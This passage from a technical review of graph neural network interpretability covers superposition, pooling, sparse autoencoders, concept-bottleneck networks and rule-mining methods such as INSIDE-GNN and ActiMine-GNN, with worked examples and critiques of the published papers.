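2. They rose again at a width of around 16, the number of classes.
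3. They fell once more.

The suggested explanation is that the network can use extra neurons either to spread out the features it already has, which lowers the overlap, or to form new ones, which raises it. The overlap usually peaked when the number of learned features stopped growing and the test loss levelled off, which fits this account. A slightly wider layer can therefore have neurons that are harder to name.

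At large widths, the class centroids came close to ideal spacing, but the node-level directions often stayed about as crowded as random ones, or more so. There are 32 node concepts and only 16 classes, so 16 neurons can't give every node concept an independent direction, which may explain part of the difference. The network is also trained to separate the classes, not the node concepts. The difference matters because the concept search uses node activations, where the overlap is worse.

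### Four cycles in 16 neurons

In the second dataset, CONJUNCTION, a graph's label depends only on its shape. The graphs contain triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, and each node's only input is its degree. Label A means a graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B means it has both a square and a pentagon. Graphs with neither label also contain two kinds of cycle, such as triangles and squares, so a network can't determine the label by detecting only one kind.

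Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 16 neurons per layer, using 250 seeds for each architecture. They probed the last layer for the concept "is in a cycle of length *ℓ*" for four values of *ℓ*. Sixteen dimensions are enough to give each of the four concepts a separate direction, but most networks did not keep them separate. The table gives the share of runs in which directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9, which means they were within 26° of lying along the same line. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.2.

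| Model and pooling | Node level, at least one pair | Node level, all pairs | Graph level, at least one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN, max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN, mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN, max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT, mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT, max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

The pairs that overlapped most often were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. When all four directions coincide, the layer has something closer to a general "in a cycle" feature than to four separate detectors. Many networks with overlapping features were still accurate, so superposition here isn't a sign of a poor model or a narrow layer.

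Two details weaken the result a little. A probe counts as having found a concept if its AUC is at least 0.60, and guessing gives 0.50, so some overlaps may come from weak probes that detect little more than membership in any cycle. The absolute cosine also counts opposite directions as shared, although a model can distinguish them by sign.

They attribute the higher figures for GCN to its averaging, which smooths out differences between neighbouring nodes. GIN applies a small neural network after each sum, which gives it more freedom to separate features. They also report that max pooling reduces sharing at the node level. The drop is clear for GCN, but the drops of 3 points for GIN and 1 for GAT are small enough to be chance with at most 250 runs. At the graph level, sharing rose under max pooling in both GIN and GAT.

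### Why these networks can recognise cycles

Some of the networks reached perfect accuracy, even though message passing provably can't detect rings, because the graphs contain other clues. Every cycle has a single anchor node that joins it to the rest of the graph. The anchor has at least three neighbours, and all the other nodes on the cycle have exactly two. A triangle therefore contains a run of two degree-two nodes, and a hexagon a run of five. The paths between anchors contain at most one such node, and side branches end in a node of degree one. A network can determine the length of a cycle from its run of degree-two nodes, without detecting that the path returns to its start.

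The trick would fail on other graphs. Message passing cannot distinguish two triangles joined by an edge from two squares that share a side, just as it cannot distinguish bicyclopentyl from decalin, so a probe for "in a triangle" gives the same answers on both. CONJUNCTION never contains squares that share a side, because its cycles don't share nodes.

These runs may also explain why similar cycle lengths overlap, since a run of two nodes looks more like a run of three than like a run of five. Pertl and colleagues instead attribute the overlap to closed walks, which detectors for different cycle lengths share. But message passing can't distinguish closed walks from other walks.

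### Sharper pooling lines features up with neurons

The choice of pooling affects whether features align with individual neurons. Suppose a graph has two nodes, each with a different feature at strength 1. The network could store the features on separate neurons, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), or rotate both by 45°, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The last two columns below show how much of each feature a linear readout can recover after pooling.

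| Storage | Pooling | Pooled vector | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate neurons | mean | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rotated | mean | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| separate neurons | max | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| rotated | max | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |

Mean pooling works equally well whether the features sit in separate neurons or are rotated so that each is spread over several, so it does not push the network toward separate neurons. Max pooling loses the second feature if the features are rotated, because it treats each neuron separately and keeps only the larger value.

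Pertl and colleagues tested a family of pooling functions between these two extremes, controlled by a parameter *p*, where *p* = 1 gives the mean and larger values come closer to the maximum. On PAIRWISE, the alignment index rose as *p* increased above 1, in both a narrow layer of 10 neurons and a wide one of 22. A likely explanation is that large activations on single neurons tend to grow, because a node's share of the gradient update to a neuron is proportional to its activation raised to the power *p* − 1. With *p* = 3, for example, an activation twice as large gets four times the update.

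Noise from irrelevant features strengthens this preference. A feature spread evenly over many neurons has a small value on each, and max pooling can easily replace a small value with noise. In simulations with 2 to 20 dimensions, vectors aligned with one axis lost less information than randomly oriented ones.

Using the sharper function in the last message-passing layer as well as in the readout also aligned the node features and reduced the sharing among them. However, in the narrow layer, alignment sometimes dropped when *p* exceeded 2, as training became less stable. Max pooling also discards counts, so a model that uses it can't count the nitro groups in a molecule.

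Some networks use fewer dimensions than they have. In certain PAIRWISE runs, the pooled vectors of all graphs lay in a space with fewer dimensions than there were learned features, so the features had to share dimensions. One cause is ReLU, which can make a neuron output zero on every graph. Replacing the final ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, made this much rarer. The loss function can also keep features in fewer dimensions. For example, three classes at 120° to each other fit in a plane, and moving one of them into a third dimension at first brings it closer to the other two, which raises the loss.

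Both datasets are artificial, so the percentages don't apply to models of molecules or social networks. The results do show that having extra neurons doesn't by itself guarantee one concept per neuron.

### Other units one can name

If single neurons don't match the concepts, there are several other things to look for in a layer.

| Unit | Gain over a single neuron | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | finds a concept spread over many neurons | needs labels for each concept, and may find information the model ignores |
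| Cluster of node vectors | uses all neurons at once and needs no list of concepts | puts each node in only one cluster, which a person has to name |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | can separate concepts that share neurons, without labels | needs much more data, and the features still need names |
| Built-in concept unit | takes part in the prediction by design | explains a new model, not an existing one |

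**Probes** test for a concept chosen in advance. *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2025) proposes using them to find which properties from graph theory a network represents, across different architectures and datasets. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network learned it or uses it. A probe for next-to(O) may well succeed even on an untrained network.

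**Clustering** needs no labels. GCExplainer groups the node vectors of a trained network with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as treating each cluster as a possible concept and showing the user the five nodes nearest its centre, each drawn with its surroundings. The user has to choose *k*. Because each node belongs to only one cluster, a carbon that is both in a ring and next to a nitro group can't appear under both concepts. Clustering works less well on whole graphs. *Subgraph Concept Networks* reports that GCExplainer and a later method found no meaningful structure after pooling, and attributes this to mean pooling diluting the few informative nodes.

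**Sparse autoencoders** look for directions without labels. They learn to rebuild each node's vector from a small number of features:

$$v \approx W\alpha + b, \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } \alpha$$

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, and *α* contains the features' activations. There are usually many more features than neurons, so concepts that share neurons can get separate features. Researchers often use this method on language models but rarely on graph networks.

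The clearest example is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, which passes messages over a mesh of 40,962 points on the globe, each with a vector of 512 numbers. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) extracted 4,096 features from the eighth of its 16 layers, with at most 32 active at any point. They then tested how well each feature, and each neuron, could detect tropical cyclones by itself. The best feature had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.48, while the best neuron scored 0.01.

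The neuron carries some information, although they call its score essentially random. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so guessing would score around 0.0002. The gap between 0.01 and 0.48 is still large, and it shows how misleading a search over single neurons can be.

Raising or lowering the cyclone feature's activation at every step made the predicted hurricane stronger or weaker, and the hurricane still developed like a real storm except at the largest increase. This result is better evidence than a match with labels because it shows that the feature affects the output.

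Some features followed the mesh instead of the weather, probably because some mesh points have more and longer connections than others. Features from an untrained copy of GraphCast also had daily and seasonal rhythms, so a rhythm alone doesn't show that the model learned anything.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied a different kind of autoencoder to SynFlowNet, a drug-discovery model that contains a graph transformer. The autoencoder compresses each molecule's pooled vector from 256 numbers to 128. If there are more features than neurons, it has too few units to represent each feature with its own unit. Its decoder is also nonlinear, so a unit doesn't correspond to a single direction. Both limitations make it less suited to undoing superposition.

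Most datasets in this literature may be too small to train an autoencoder, and this is the main obstacle. MacMillan and Ouellette had 2.39 billion node vectors for each layer, whereas MUTAG has about 3,400 atoms. Even an autoencoder that expands 64 neurons into 512 features has about 65,000 weights.

### Networks with built-in concepts

Researchers who can train a new model can build a layer of concepts into it. The Concept Graph Networks of Magister and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns a node's vector into positive numbers that add up to 1. The networks then divide these numbers by the largest one and round each result to 0 or 1. Nodes with the same code of zeros and ones share a concept, so *m* neurons allow up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> concepts.

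Each concept is represented by the whole code, not a single neuron. In one of the paper's examples, "grid nodes" have the code (0, 1) and "circle nodes" have (1, 1), so the second neuron is active for both. The paper's worked example of the encoding leaves out the division. It turns (2.2, 1.8) into the code (1, 0), but dividing the softmax values by the largest one gives (1, 0.67), which rounds to (1, 1). Without the division, two values that add up to 1 could never both exceed the threshold of 0.5.

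These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones of the same size, except on one artificial dataset, where they were about 8 points more accurate. Completeness here means how well a decision tree trained on the concepts alone predicts the label. On this measure, the built-in concepts scored up to about 12 points higher than GCExplainer's. An expert can also correct a node's code by hand and run the model's prediction again.

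Two successors from 2026 extend the idea. *Subgraph Concept Networks* divides each graph into a fixed number of overlapping parts and gives each part an importance score. On Mutagenicity, it reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for a simpler concept network. Completeness was only 57% using the concepts of the parts alone and 77% with the importance scores included, so the scores contain much of the information. Using too few parts can put different patterns in the same part. In one example, a grid and a house shared a part with an importance of 0.76, while parts of the irrelevant background scored between 0.55 and 0.74.

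*Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) forms concepts at every layer, so a user can follow how they develop. In an artificial dataset of houses attached to a larger graph, one network gave the same concept to two house nodes and a background node after its second layer. Its attention weights favoured the house nodes (0.48 and 0.34, against 0.18 for the background node), but attention made up only a tenth of the weighting in that layer. On the Mutagenicity dataset, the last layer's concepts were no more complete than those from a GCN with a softmax added (72% and 73%).

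None of these networks has to learn concepts that people recognise. In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts before training units to represent them. They collect the computation trees in the training graphs, keep those most informative about the class, and train one unit per tree to predict how strongly that tree is present in a graph. A sparse linear layer then turns the units' outputs into class scores. Each unit has a known target and a visible weight, but a computation tree can be hard to read, and the unit may predict its presence only approximately.

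### Deciding which unit to use

For an existing model, it makes sense to start with single neurons and move on only if they fail.

1. Set some graphs aside. For each concept, find the best-matching neuron and train a probe on the whole layer, then compare them on the graphs set aside, using the same measure for both.
2. Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If it does equally well, the concept may simply follow from adding up the neighbours' features.
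3. If the best neuron does nearly as well as the probe, use the neuron, but check whether it also fires for other concepts. If several neurons do well individually, they are redundant and can share a name.
4. If the probe does much better than any neuron, use the probe's direction.
5. Compare the directions of different concepts. If two nearly coincide, a broader name such as "in a small cycle" is safer than two specific ones.
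6. Change the activations along the chosen direction and see whether the prediction changes.
7. If nothing on the list fits, look for groups of neurons that fire together, or cluster the node vectors. With millions of node vectors, a sparse autoencoder is also worth trying. The concept search can then run on its features exactly as it does on neurons.

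## Finding groups of neurons that fire together

In the earlier example of three concepts stored in two neurons, neither neuron had a simple description, but the two were active together mainly on nitro groups. Long-standing data mining methods can find such combinations without a predefined list of concepts. They use which neurons are active at which nodes and how the model classifies the graphs. The methods return sets of neurons, such as "neurons 1 and 6, in graphs of class 1", and someone still has to work out what each set responds to.

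### The activation matrix

The search starts from a binary table called the activation matrix. It has a row for every node of every graph and a column for every neuron in one layer. An entry is 1 if the neuron is active on that node. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count any activation above zero as active. In the toy layer from the first section, the carbon of the nitro fragment has the row (0, 1), and the nitrogen and both oxygens have (1, 0). For the molecules in Mutagenicity, each layer's matrix has about 131,000 rows and 20 columns.

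An activation rule pairs a set of neurons with a class. A graph supports the rule if the model assigns it to that class and at least one of its nodes activates every neuron in the set. Neurons outside the set can be active or inactive, so a rule can't require a neuron to be inactive. In the example with three concepts, the pair of neurons isolates nitro groups, but no set isolates atoms bonded to chlorine, because the neuron that fires for them also fires for nitro groups.

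INSIDE-GNN, the method of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, searches for such rules in each layer of a network with two classes. They illustrate the method with four small graphs and a layer of six neurons. The table lists the active neurons at each node.

| Graph | Class | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | |
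| G2 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5, 6 | |
| G3 | 0 | none | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 5 | 2, 5, 6 | |
| G4 | 0 | 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Neurons 1 and 6 are active together at two nodes of G1 and one node of G2. Both graphs belong to class 1, and the two neurons are never active together in class 0.

### Scoring a rule by how surprising it is

Some neurons are active on most nodes, and some nodes activate most neurons, so many combinations occur for no other reason. INSIDE-GNN discounts these with a background model, which gives each neuron *k* at each node *v* a probability *P*(*v*, *k*) of being active. The probabilities have to reproduce two sets of totals: how many nodes activate each neuron, and how many neurons each node activates. Many different tables of probabilities would do so. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the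 one that assumes the least beyond those totals. Its general form is

$$P(v,k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_v + b_k)}}$$

with one number *a<sub>v</sub>* for each node and one number *b<sub>k</sub>* for each neuron.

An event with probability *P* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits of information, so a coin toss carries one bit and an event with a probability of 1/8 carries three. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, a short paper from 2022, describe this as the length of the best code for telling someone about the event if they know only the background model. The information content (IC) of a rule adds up the bits over its neurons and its supporting graphs. If several nodes in a graph qualify, only the most surprising one counts:

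$$\mathrm{IC}(A \to c) = \sum_{G \,\in\, \mathrm{support}} \ \max_{v \in G}\Big(-\sum_{k \in A} \log_2 P(v,k)\Big)$$

For neurons 1 and 6, the published example gives the following.

| Node | *P* for neuron 1 | *P* for neuron 6 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, node 1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| G2, node 2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.10 |

The information content is therefore 3.13 bits. Adding a neuron to a set never lowers the information content at a given node, although fewer graphs may then support the rule. Longer sets are harder to understand, so the method divides the information content by a description length of 1 + 0.6 × (number of neurons). For two neurons, the description length is 2.2, so the score is 3.13/2.2 ≈ 1.42.

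The last step is to subtract the score the same neurons get in the other class. Here they never fire together in class 0, so there is nothing to subtract. If one class has fewer graphs, a weight raises its score. In the AIDS dataset, where one class has about four times as many graphs as the other, the weight is about four.

The numbers in the example don't quite match the paper. The columns in Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' table of probabilities seem to run from the most active neuron to the least active, not from neuron 1 to neuron 6. The value of 0.99 belongs to neuron 5, which is active on 13 of the 21 nodes, while neuron 1 is active on only five. With the columns matched correctly, the information content is 3.85 bits and the score is 1.75. The probabilities also reproduce the totals only roughly. For example, node 1 of G3 has no active neurons, but its probabilities add up to 1.07.

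The constant 1 in the description length affects how the rules rank, although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose one neuron carries 2 bits and a pair carries 3. The pair scores higher with the constant (1.36 to 1.25), but the single neuron scores higher without it (3.33 to 2.50). The constant stops the method from strongly preferring very short rules, so it deserves as much thought as the 0.6.

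### Why the background model changes after each rule

Ranking rules by score alone would fill the list with variations on the best one. To avoid this, INSIDE-GNN treats each rule it reports as known to the reader. It sets the probabilities of the rule's neurons to 1 at every node where they are active together. Since log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0, the rule then carries no information, and any overlapping rule is scored only on the information it adds.

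In the toy example, the set {1, 2, 6} differs from the first rule by only one neuron and occurs at nodes 1 and 3 of G1. The set {3, 4, 5} involves different neurons and occurs in G1, G2 and G4. Their scores for class 1, with the columns of the probability table matched up, are as follows:

| Set | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
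| 3, 4, 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Before the update, the near-duplicate ranks well above {3, 4, 5}. Afterwards, only neuron 2 contributes to the near-duplicate's rank, and {3, 4, 5} ranks above it.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to mine association rules from deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network. The attempt produced so many patterns that most of the results were unusable.

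### Searching through the sets

A layer of 20 neurons has about a million possible sets of neurons. INSIDE-GNN explores them with a branch-and-bound search, which builds sets one neuron at a time and abandons a branch as soon as that branch can't contain a better rule. For each neuron, the search first tries adding it and then tries leaving it out for good. The search uses two tests to decide when to abandon a branch.

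The first test uses closure. If adding a neuron to a set leaves the supporting graphs unchanged, the search doesn't need to consider the smaller set separately. For example, neuron 1 occurs in G1 and G2, and neuron 6 also occurs in both, so the search can go straight to the pair. If the search has already left out the neuron that could be added, it has covered this case before and stops.

This stopping rule can miss sets of neurons when support only requires *some* node in each graph to match. Once the search has finished with neuron 1 and left it out, the set is empty again, and both G1 and G2 support it. Both would still support it with neuron 1 added, so the published rule, read literally, ends the search before it reaches {3, 4, 5}, which also occurs in both graphs but at different nodes. Anyone reimplementing the method should check for missed sets, for instance by comparing the results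 with a full enumeration on a small layer.

The second test computes an upper bound on the score of every set that extends the current one. The bound combines the best case for each part of the score:

- In the target class, every remaining neuron joins the set without losing a single supporting graph, while the description length stays as short as it is now.
- In the other class, the only graphs that count are those certain to support every extension, and they contribute only the bits of the current neurons, divided by the longest possible description length.

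For example, suppose a set of two neurons occurs in five graphs of the target class, and adding all the remaining neurons would give at most 4 bits per graph. If no graph in the other class is certain to support the extensions, the bound is 5 × 4/2.2, or about 9.1. If the search has already found a rule with a score of 12, it can skip the whole branch. (The published formula combines the current and remaining neurons with a bitwise AND, which would always give the empty set. The proof needs their union.)

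The number of sets doubles with each extra neuron, so a layer of 64 neurons, like those of Xuanyuan and colleagues, would have about 18 quintillion. The bounds may not reduce this number enough. In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues analyse heuristic searches, which are not guaranteed to find the best rule.

### How well the rules stand in for the model

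Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues ran INSIDE-GNN on three-layer networks trained on six datasets. They kept only rules with a score above 10, and at most ten rules for each layer and class, or up to 60 per network. The score threshold is easier to pass in a large dataset because the score adds up bits over graphs.

Most rules were active on more than one node of a graph. Rules from the first layer covered the most nodes, presumably because they capture common features of a node's immediate neighbours. The rules that best separated the classes came from the last layer. Some rules were about equally common in both classes. Such a rule can still score highly, because the same neurons being active together is more surprising at a node where few others are active, and one class may have more of these nodes.

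To test whether the rules together capture what the model does, they counted how many nodes in each graph activate each rule. They then trained a decision tree to predict the model's output from these counts, and measured how often its predictions matched the model's output on test graphs.

| Dataset | Rules | Agreement with the model | Graphs in the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 20 | 98% | 50% |
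| AIDS | 60 | 96% | 80% |
| BBBP | 60 | 89% | 76% |
| Mutagenicity | 60 | 87% | 55% |
| PROTEINS | 29 | 87% | 60% |
| DD | 47 | 86% | 58% |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how often a tree would agree with the model if it always predicted the larger class. The estimate is rough because it uses the dataset's labels, and the model's predictions may be divided differently. Compared with this baseline, 89% for BBBP is much less impressive than 87% for Mutagenicity.

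The agreement is good evidence that the neuron sets retain most of the information behind the model's decisions. It is weaker evidence that the presence of a rule indicates its class. The tree isn't told which class a rule belongs to, and it can use a high count of a "class 1" rule as evidence for class 0. It also uses the number of matching nodes, whereas a rule requires only one. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that this number can separate the classes even when the rule's presence doesn't. In their short paper, they also tested how well the model's prediction holds up when they keep only the nodes that match a single rule. They think the results suggest that one rule is not enough to classify a graph correctly.

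The experiment also lacks a natural comparison with a tree trained on single neurons. The network has three layers of 20 neurons, so counting the nodes on which each neuron is active would give 60 numbers per graph, as many as the largest rule sets. If a tree trained on those counts agreed with the model as often as one trained on the groups, the groups would add nothing to accuracy, though they might still be easier to interpret. Random sets of neurons would be another baseline, since the model computes its output from the last layer's activations and almost any summary of them should carry some information about that output.

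Agreement doesn't make the model understandable either. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is not yet interpretable, because its inputs are still sets of neurons. *LogicXGNN* extends this criticism to rule-based explanations in general, which researchers often optimise and test in a space of hidden features that users can't interpret. Its own procedure is similar, but it designs the hidden features so that each one can be traced to a subgraph. It records which of these yes/no features each correctly classified graph has and trains a decision tree on the resulting binary table, with the depth of the tree controlling how complex the rules get.

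### Frequent sets instead of surprising ones

*ActiMine-GNN*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raj and Mileo, replaces the search for surprising sets with a search for frequent ones. Raj and Mileo think INSIDE-GNN's repeated searches require too much computation for larger graphs. Their method borrows from shopping basket analysis, which looks for products that people often buy together. It treats each node as a basket and the node's active neurons as the products in it.

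1. Choose a threshold for each neuron on validation data, and build the activation matrix.
2. Find all sets of neurons that are active together on at least a minimum share of nodes.
3. Drop every set that isn't closed, meaning that a larger set occurs on exactly the same nodes.
4. Rank the remaining sets by how strongly they are associated with a class, and keep up to 100 per layer.
5. Train a decision tree on how common each set is in each graph, with at most four tests in a row.
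6. Read each path through the tree as a rule.

The second step uses an algorithm called FP-growth. It lists each node's active neurons from most to least common overall, then merges lists that start the same way into a tree. In the toy example, neuron 5 is the most common, followed by neuron 3. Ten nodes have lists that start with 5 and 3, so the tree stores this beginning once, with a count of ten. To find the frequent sets that contain a particular neuron, the algorithm follows only the branches where that neuron appears.

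The ranking uses three standard measures. Support is the share of all nodes on which the set is active. Confidence is the share of graphs containing the set that belong to the class. Lift divides the confidence by the share of all graphs that belong to the class, so a lift of 1 means that graphs containing the set belong to the class at the same rate as graphs overall. The values for class 1 in the toy example are as follows.

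| Set | Nodes | Support | Found in | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 10 | 0.48 | all four graphs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2, 6 | 8 | 0.38 | G1, G3, G4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.24 | G1, G2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, 6 | 3 | 0.14 | G1, G2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The most frequent pair doesn't help tell the classes apart, which is why the method needs confidence and lift as well as support. Neuron 3 is never active without neuron 5, so the set {3} isn't closed and the method discards it. The sets {1} and {1, 6} occur in the same graphs but on different numbers of nodes, so the method keeps both, whereas INSIDE-GNN would treat them as one. ActiMine-GNN has no equivalent of INSIDE-GNN's update after each rule, apart from an optional filter based on a background model, so its top 100 may contain many sets that differ by a neuron or a few nodes.

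Raj and Mileo tested the method on BA-2Motifs, AIDS and BBBP and obtained 8 to 15 rules per layer. One rule for the second layer of the BA-2Motifs network predicts a five-node cycle if at least one node activates set 13 and at least one activates set 27. Such a rule is easier to follow than a tree of unlimited depth, although the two sets still need a description. Deeper trees gave much longer rules and fitted only slightly better.

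According to the paper's formula, the tree learns to predict the dataset's labels rather than the model's output, which weakens the link between these rules and the model. On BBBP, the model gets about 15% of its training graphs wrong, so a tree trained on the labels may learn how the model should have used its activations instead of how it did. Training the tree on the model's predictions would be a simple fix. Raj and Mileo also trained a larger model on the rule counts and describe its agreement with the network as high, but they list measuring such agreement as future work. Their detailed results instead measure how well the highlighted parts of each graph preserve the prediction.

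The paper describes some details inconsistently. The text describes building each basket from a node and its neighbours, but the formula uses one node at a time. The tree's inputs are fractions of nodes in the formula but counts in the printed rules. This difference matters when graphs vary in size.

### Mapping which neurons rise and fall together

ActiMine-GNN grew out of Functional-Semantic Activation Mapping (FSAM), an earlier method by the same researchers. FSAM draws a graph of each layer, with lines joining neurons that have related activations, and doesn't produce rules. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) traces such co-activation graphs to work from 2021 on other kinds of neural networks. It applies them to systems that learn by trial and error, and uses the PageRank algorithm to find neurons that are strongly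 correlated with many other influential neurons.

To build the map, Raj and Mileo (2026), in *Towards Semantic Understanding of Graph Neural Network Layers Embedding*, compute Spearman's rank correlation over all nodes for each pair of neurons in a layer. This measures how consistently one neuron's activation is high where the other's is high. They remove the lines that aren't statistically significant, then use the Louvain algorithm to divide the neurons into communities, so that more of the correlation falls within communities than expected by chance. They also correlate each neuron with each class that the model predicts, to see which neurons are specific to a class.

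Correlation doesn't need a threshold for when a neuron counts as active, but it only compares neurons in pairs. Suppose three neurons have the activation patterns (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three nodes and are inactive on seven others. Each pair has a correlation of 0.38, so the three could well be placed in one community. But they are never all active at the same node, so INSIDE-GNN and ActiMine-GNN would never report them as a set.

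Raj and Mileo used the map to study what happens as networks get deeper. They trained networks with one to four layers of 32 neurons to classify the nodes of a single large graph, such as researchers in a co-authorship network or products that people buy together. They conclude that deeper layers can lose class-specific neurons, as the neurons' activations for different classes increasingly overlap. They attribute this to the over-smoothing described earlier.

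| Layers | Coauthor CS: accuracy | Correlation | Amazon Computers: accuracy | Correlation | Amazon Photos: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.59 | 89% | 0.68 | 95% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.76 | 91% | 0.63 | 96% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.82 | 88% | 0.79 | 94% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.83 | 86% | 0.92 | 93% | 0.78 |

The communities, which Raj and Mileo describe by their associated classes, changed too. With one layer, machine learning, data mining, language processing and AI shared a community in the co-authorship network. With four layers, AI had its own community, and machine learning shared one with seven other fields, including robotics, theory and programming languages. Mistakes rose from 5.2% to 6.1%.

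The conclusion is plausible, since over-smoothing is well documented, but these numbers are weak evidence for it because it isn't clear what the correlation in the table measures. A note describes it as the association between measures taken from the map and the model's accuracy. The discussion treats it as the amount of overlap between neurons, and elsewhere as the link between how similar two classes are and how often the model confuses them. If it is the last of these, a rising value would mean that a growing share of the model's mistakes are between similar classes, which could happen without any neuron becoming less specific.

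The results also conflict in places. For Amazon Photos, the four-layer network has the lowest accuracy in one table and the fewest mistakes in another. For Amazon Computers, the correlation falls slightly when the network gains a second layer. This is interpreted in one passage as a sign that the classes remain well separated, and in another as a sign that the model may be right for the wrong reasons. The drop in accuracy from one layer to four is statistically significant for two of the three datasets in the table, but not for Amazon Photos. The experiment compares separate networks of different depths, so it doesn't show that neurons become less specific from one layer to the next within a network. A more direct test would be to plot each neuron's correlation with each class, layer by layer in one trained network, and repeat this over several random seeds.

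### Choosing between the methods

| | INSIDE-GNN | ActiMine-GNN | FSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron is active | above zero | above a tuned threshold | no threshold |
| Looks for | sets that are surprising in one class | frequent sets associated with one class | communities of correlated neurons |
| Limits duplicates by | updating the background model | dropping sets that aren't closed | putting each neuron in one community |
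| Keeps | up to 10 rules per layer and class | up to 100 sets per layer, condensed into 8 to 15 rules | every layer's map |

With a threshold of zero after ReLU, a 0 in the matrix means that the neuron passes nothing on from that node. With a higher threshold, a 0 may also represent a weak activation, and weak activations on many nodes can add up to a large value in the readout. But a threshold of zero does not distinguish weak activations from strong ones, and some neurons may be slightly active on almost every node. Running the search with both kinds of threshold would show which rules depend on the choice.

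Neurons that are active everywhere are a problem for both rule-mining methods. Adding such a neuron to a set never changes where the set occurs, so every closed set includes it even though it is uninformative. In INSIDE-GNN, it adds no information to a rule but lengthens the description, which lowers the rule's score. Removing these neurons from the matrix before the search avoids the problem.

Whether to look for surprising or frequent sets depends on the purpose. INSIDE-GNN's scoring is better for producing a short list of distinct patterns to inspect by hand, because it discounts what the reader already knows. For predicting the model's output from the patterns, near-duplicates do less harm, and a frequency search followed by a shallow tree is simpler to run. But a frequency search can miss a rare pattern that decides a few predictions. ActiMine-GNN considers minimum supports of 1% to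 10% of nodes, and a nitro group in a minority of molecules could easily fall below the chosen minimum.

Keeping more rules usually makes the tree match the model more closely but leaves more sets to describe. INSIDE-GNN reached its limit of 60 rules on AIDS, BBBP and Mutagenicity, so the networks for these datasets may contain more rules that would have passed the score threshold. A long list also makes chance findings more likely. Raj and Mileo apply a standard correction for testing many sets at once. As with concept formulas, a simpler safeguard is to set some graphs aside and keep only the rules that still favour the same class on them.

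## Describing activation patterns as subgraphs

A chemist can't do much with a rule such as "neurons 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are active together in graphs of class 1" until someone grounds it by linking it to a pattern that a person can find in a graph. Researchers have done this by looking for what the nodes that activate a rule have in common, by building a new graph that fits the rule, and by defining the patterns from the start so that each has a known shape.

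### What the firing nodes have in common

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining method that looks for simple descriptions that fit one set of examples much better than the rest. Here the examples are nodes, and the set to describe contains the nodes where all of a rule's neurons fire. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues score each description by its weighted relative accuracy:

$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(P)=\frac{|P|}{|D|}\left(\frac{|P\cap F|}{|P|}-\frac{|F|}{|D|}\right)$$

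where *D* contains all the examples, *F* those where the rule fires, and *P* those that fit the description. The bracket measures how much more often the rule fires on nodes that fit the description than on nodes in general. The factor in front rewards descriptions that fit many nodes. Suppose a rule fires on 40 nodes out of 100.

| Nodes that fit the description | Of these, nodes where the rule fires | Calculation | WRAcc |
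|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) | 0.06 |
| 30 | 27 | 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) | 0.15 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.6 × (0.67 − 0.4) | 0.16 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) | 0.24 |

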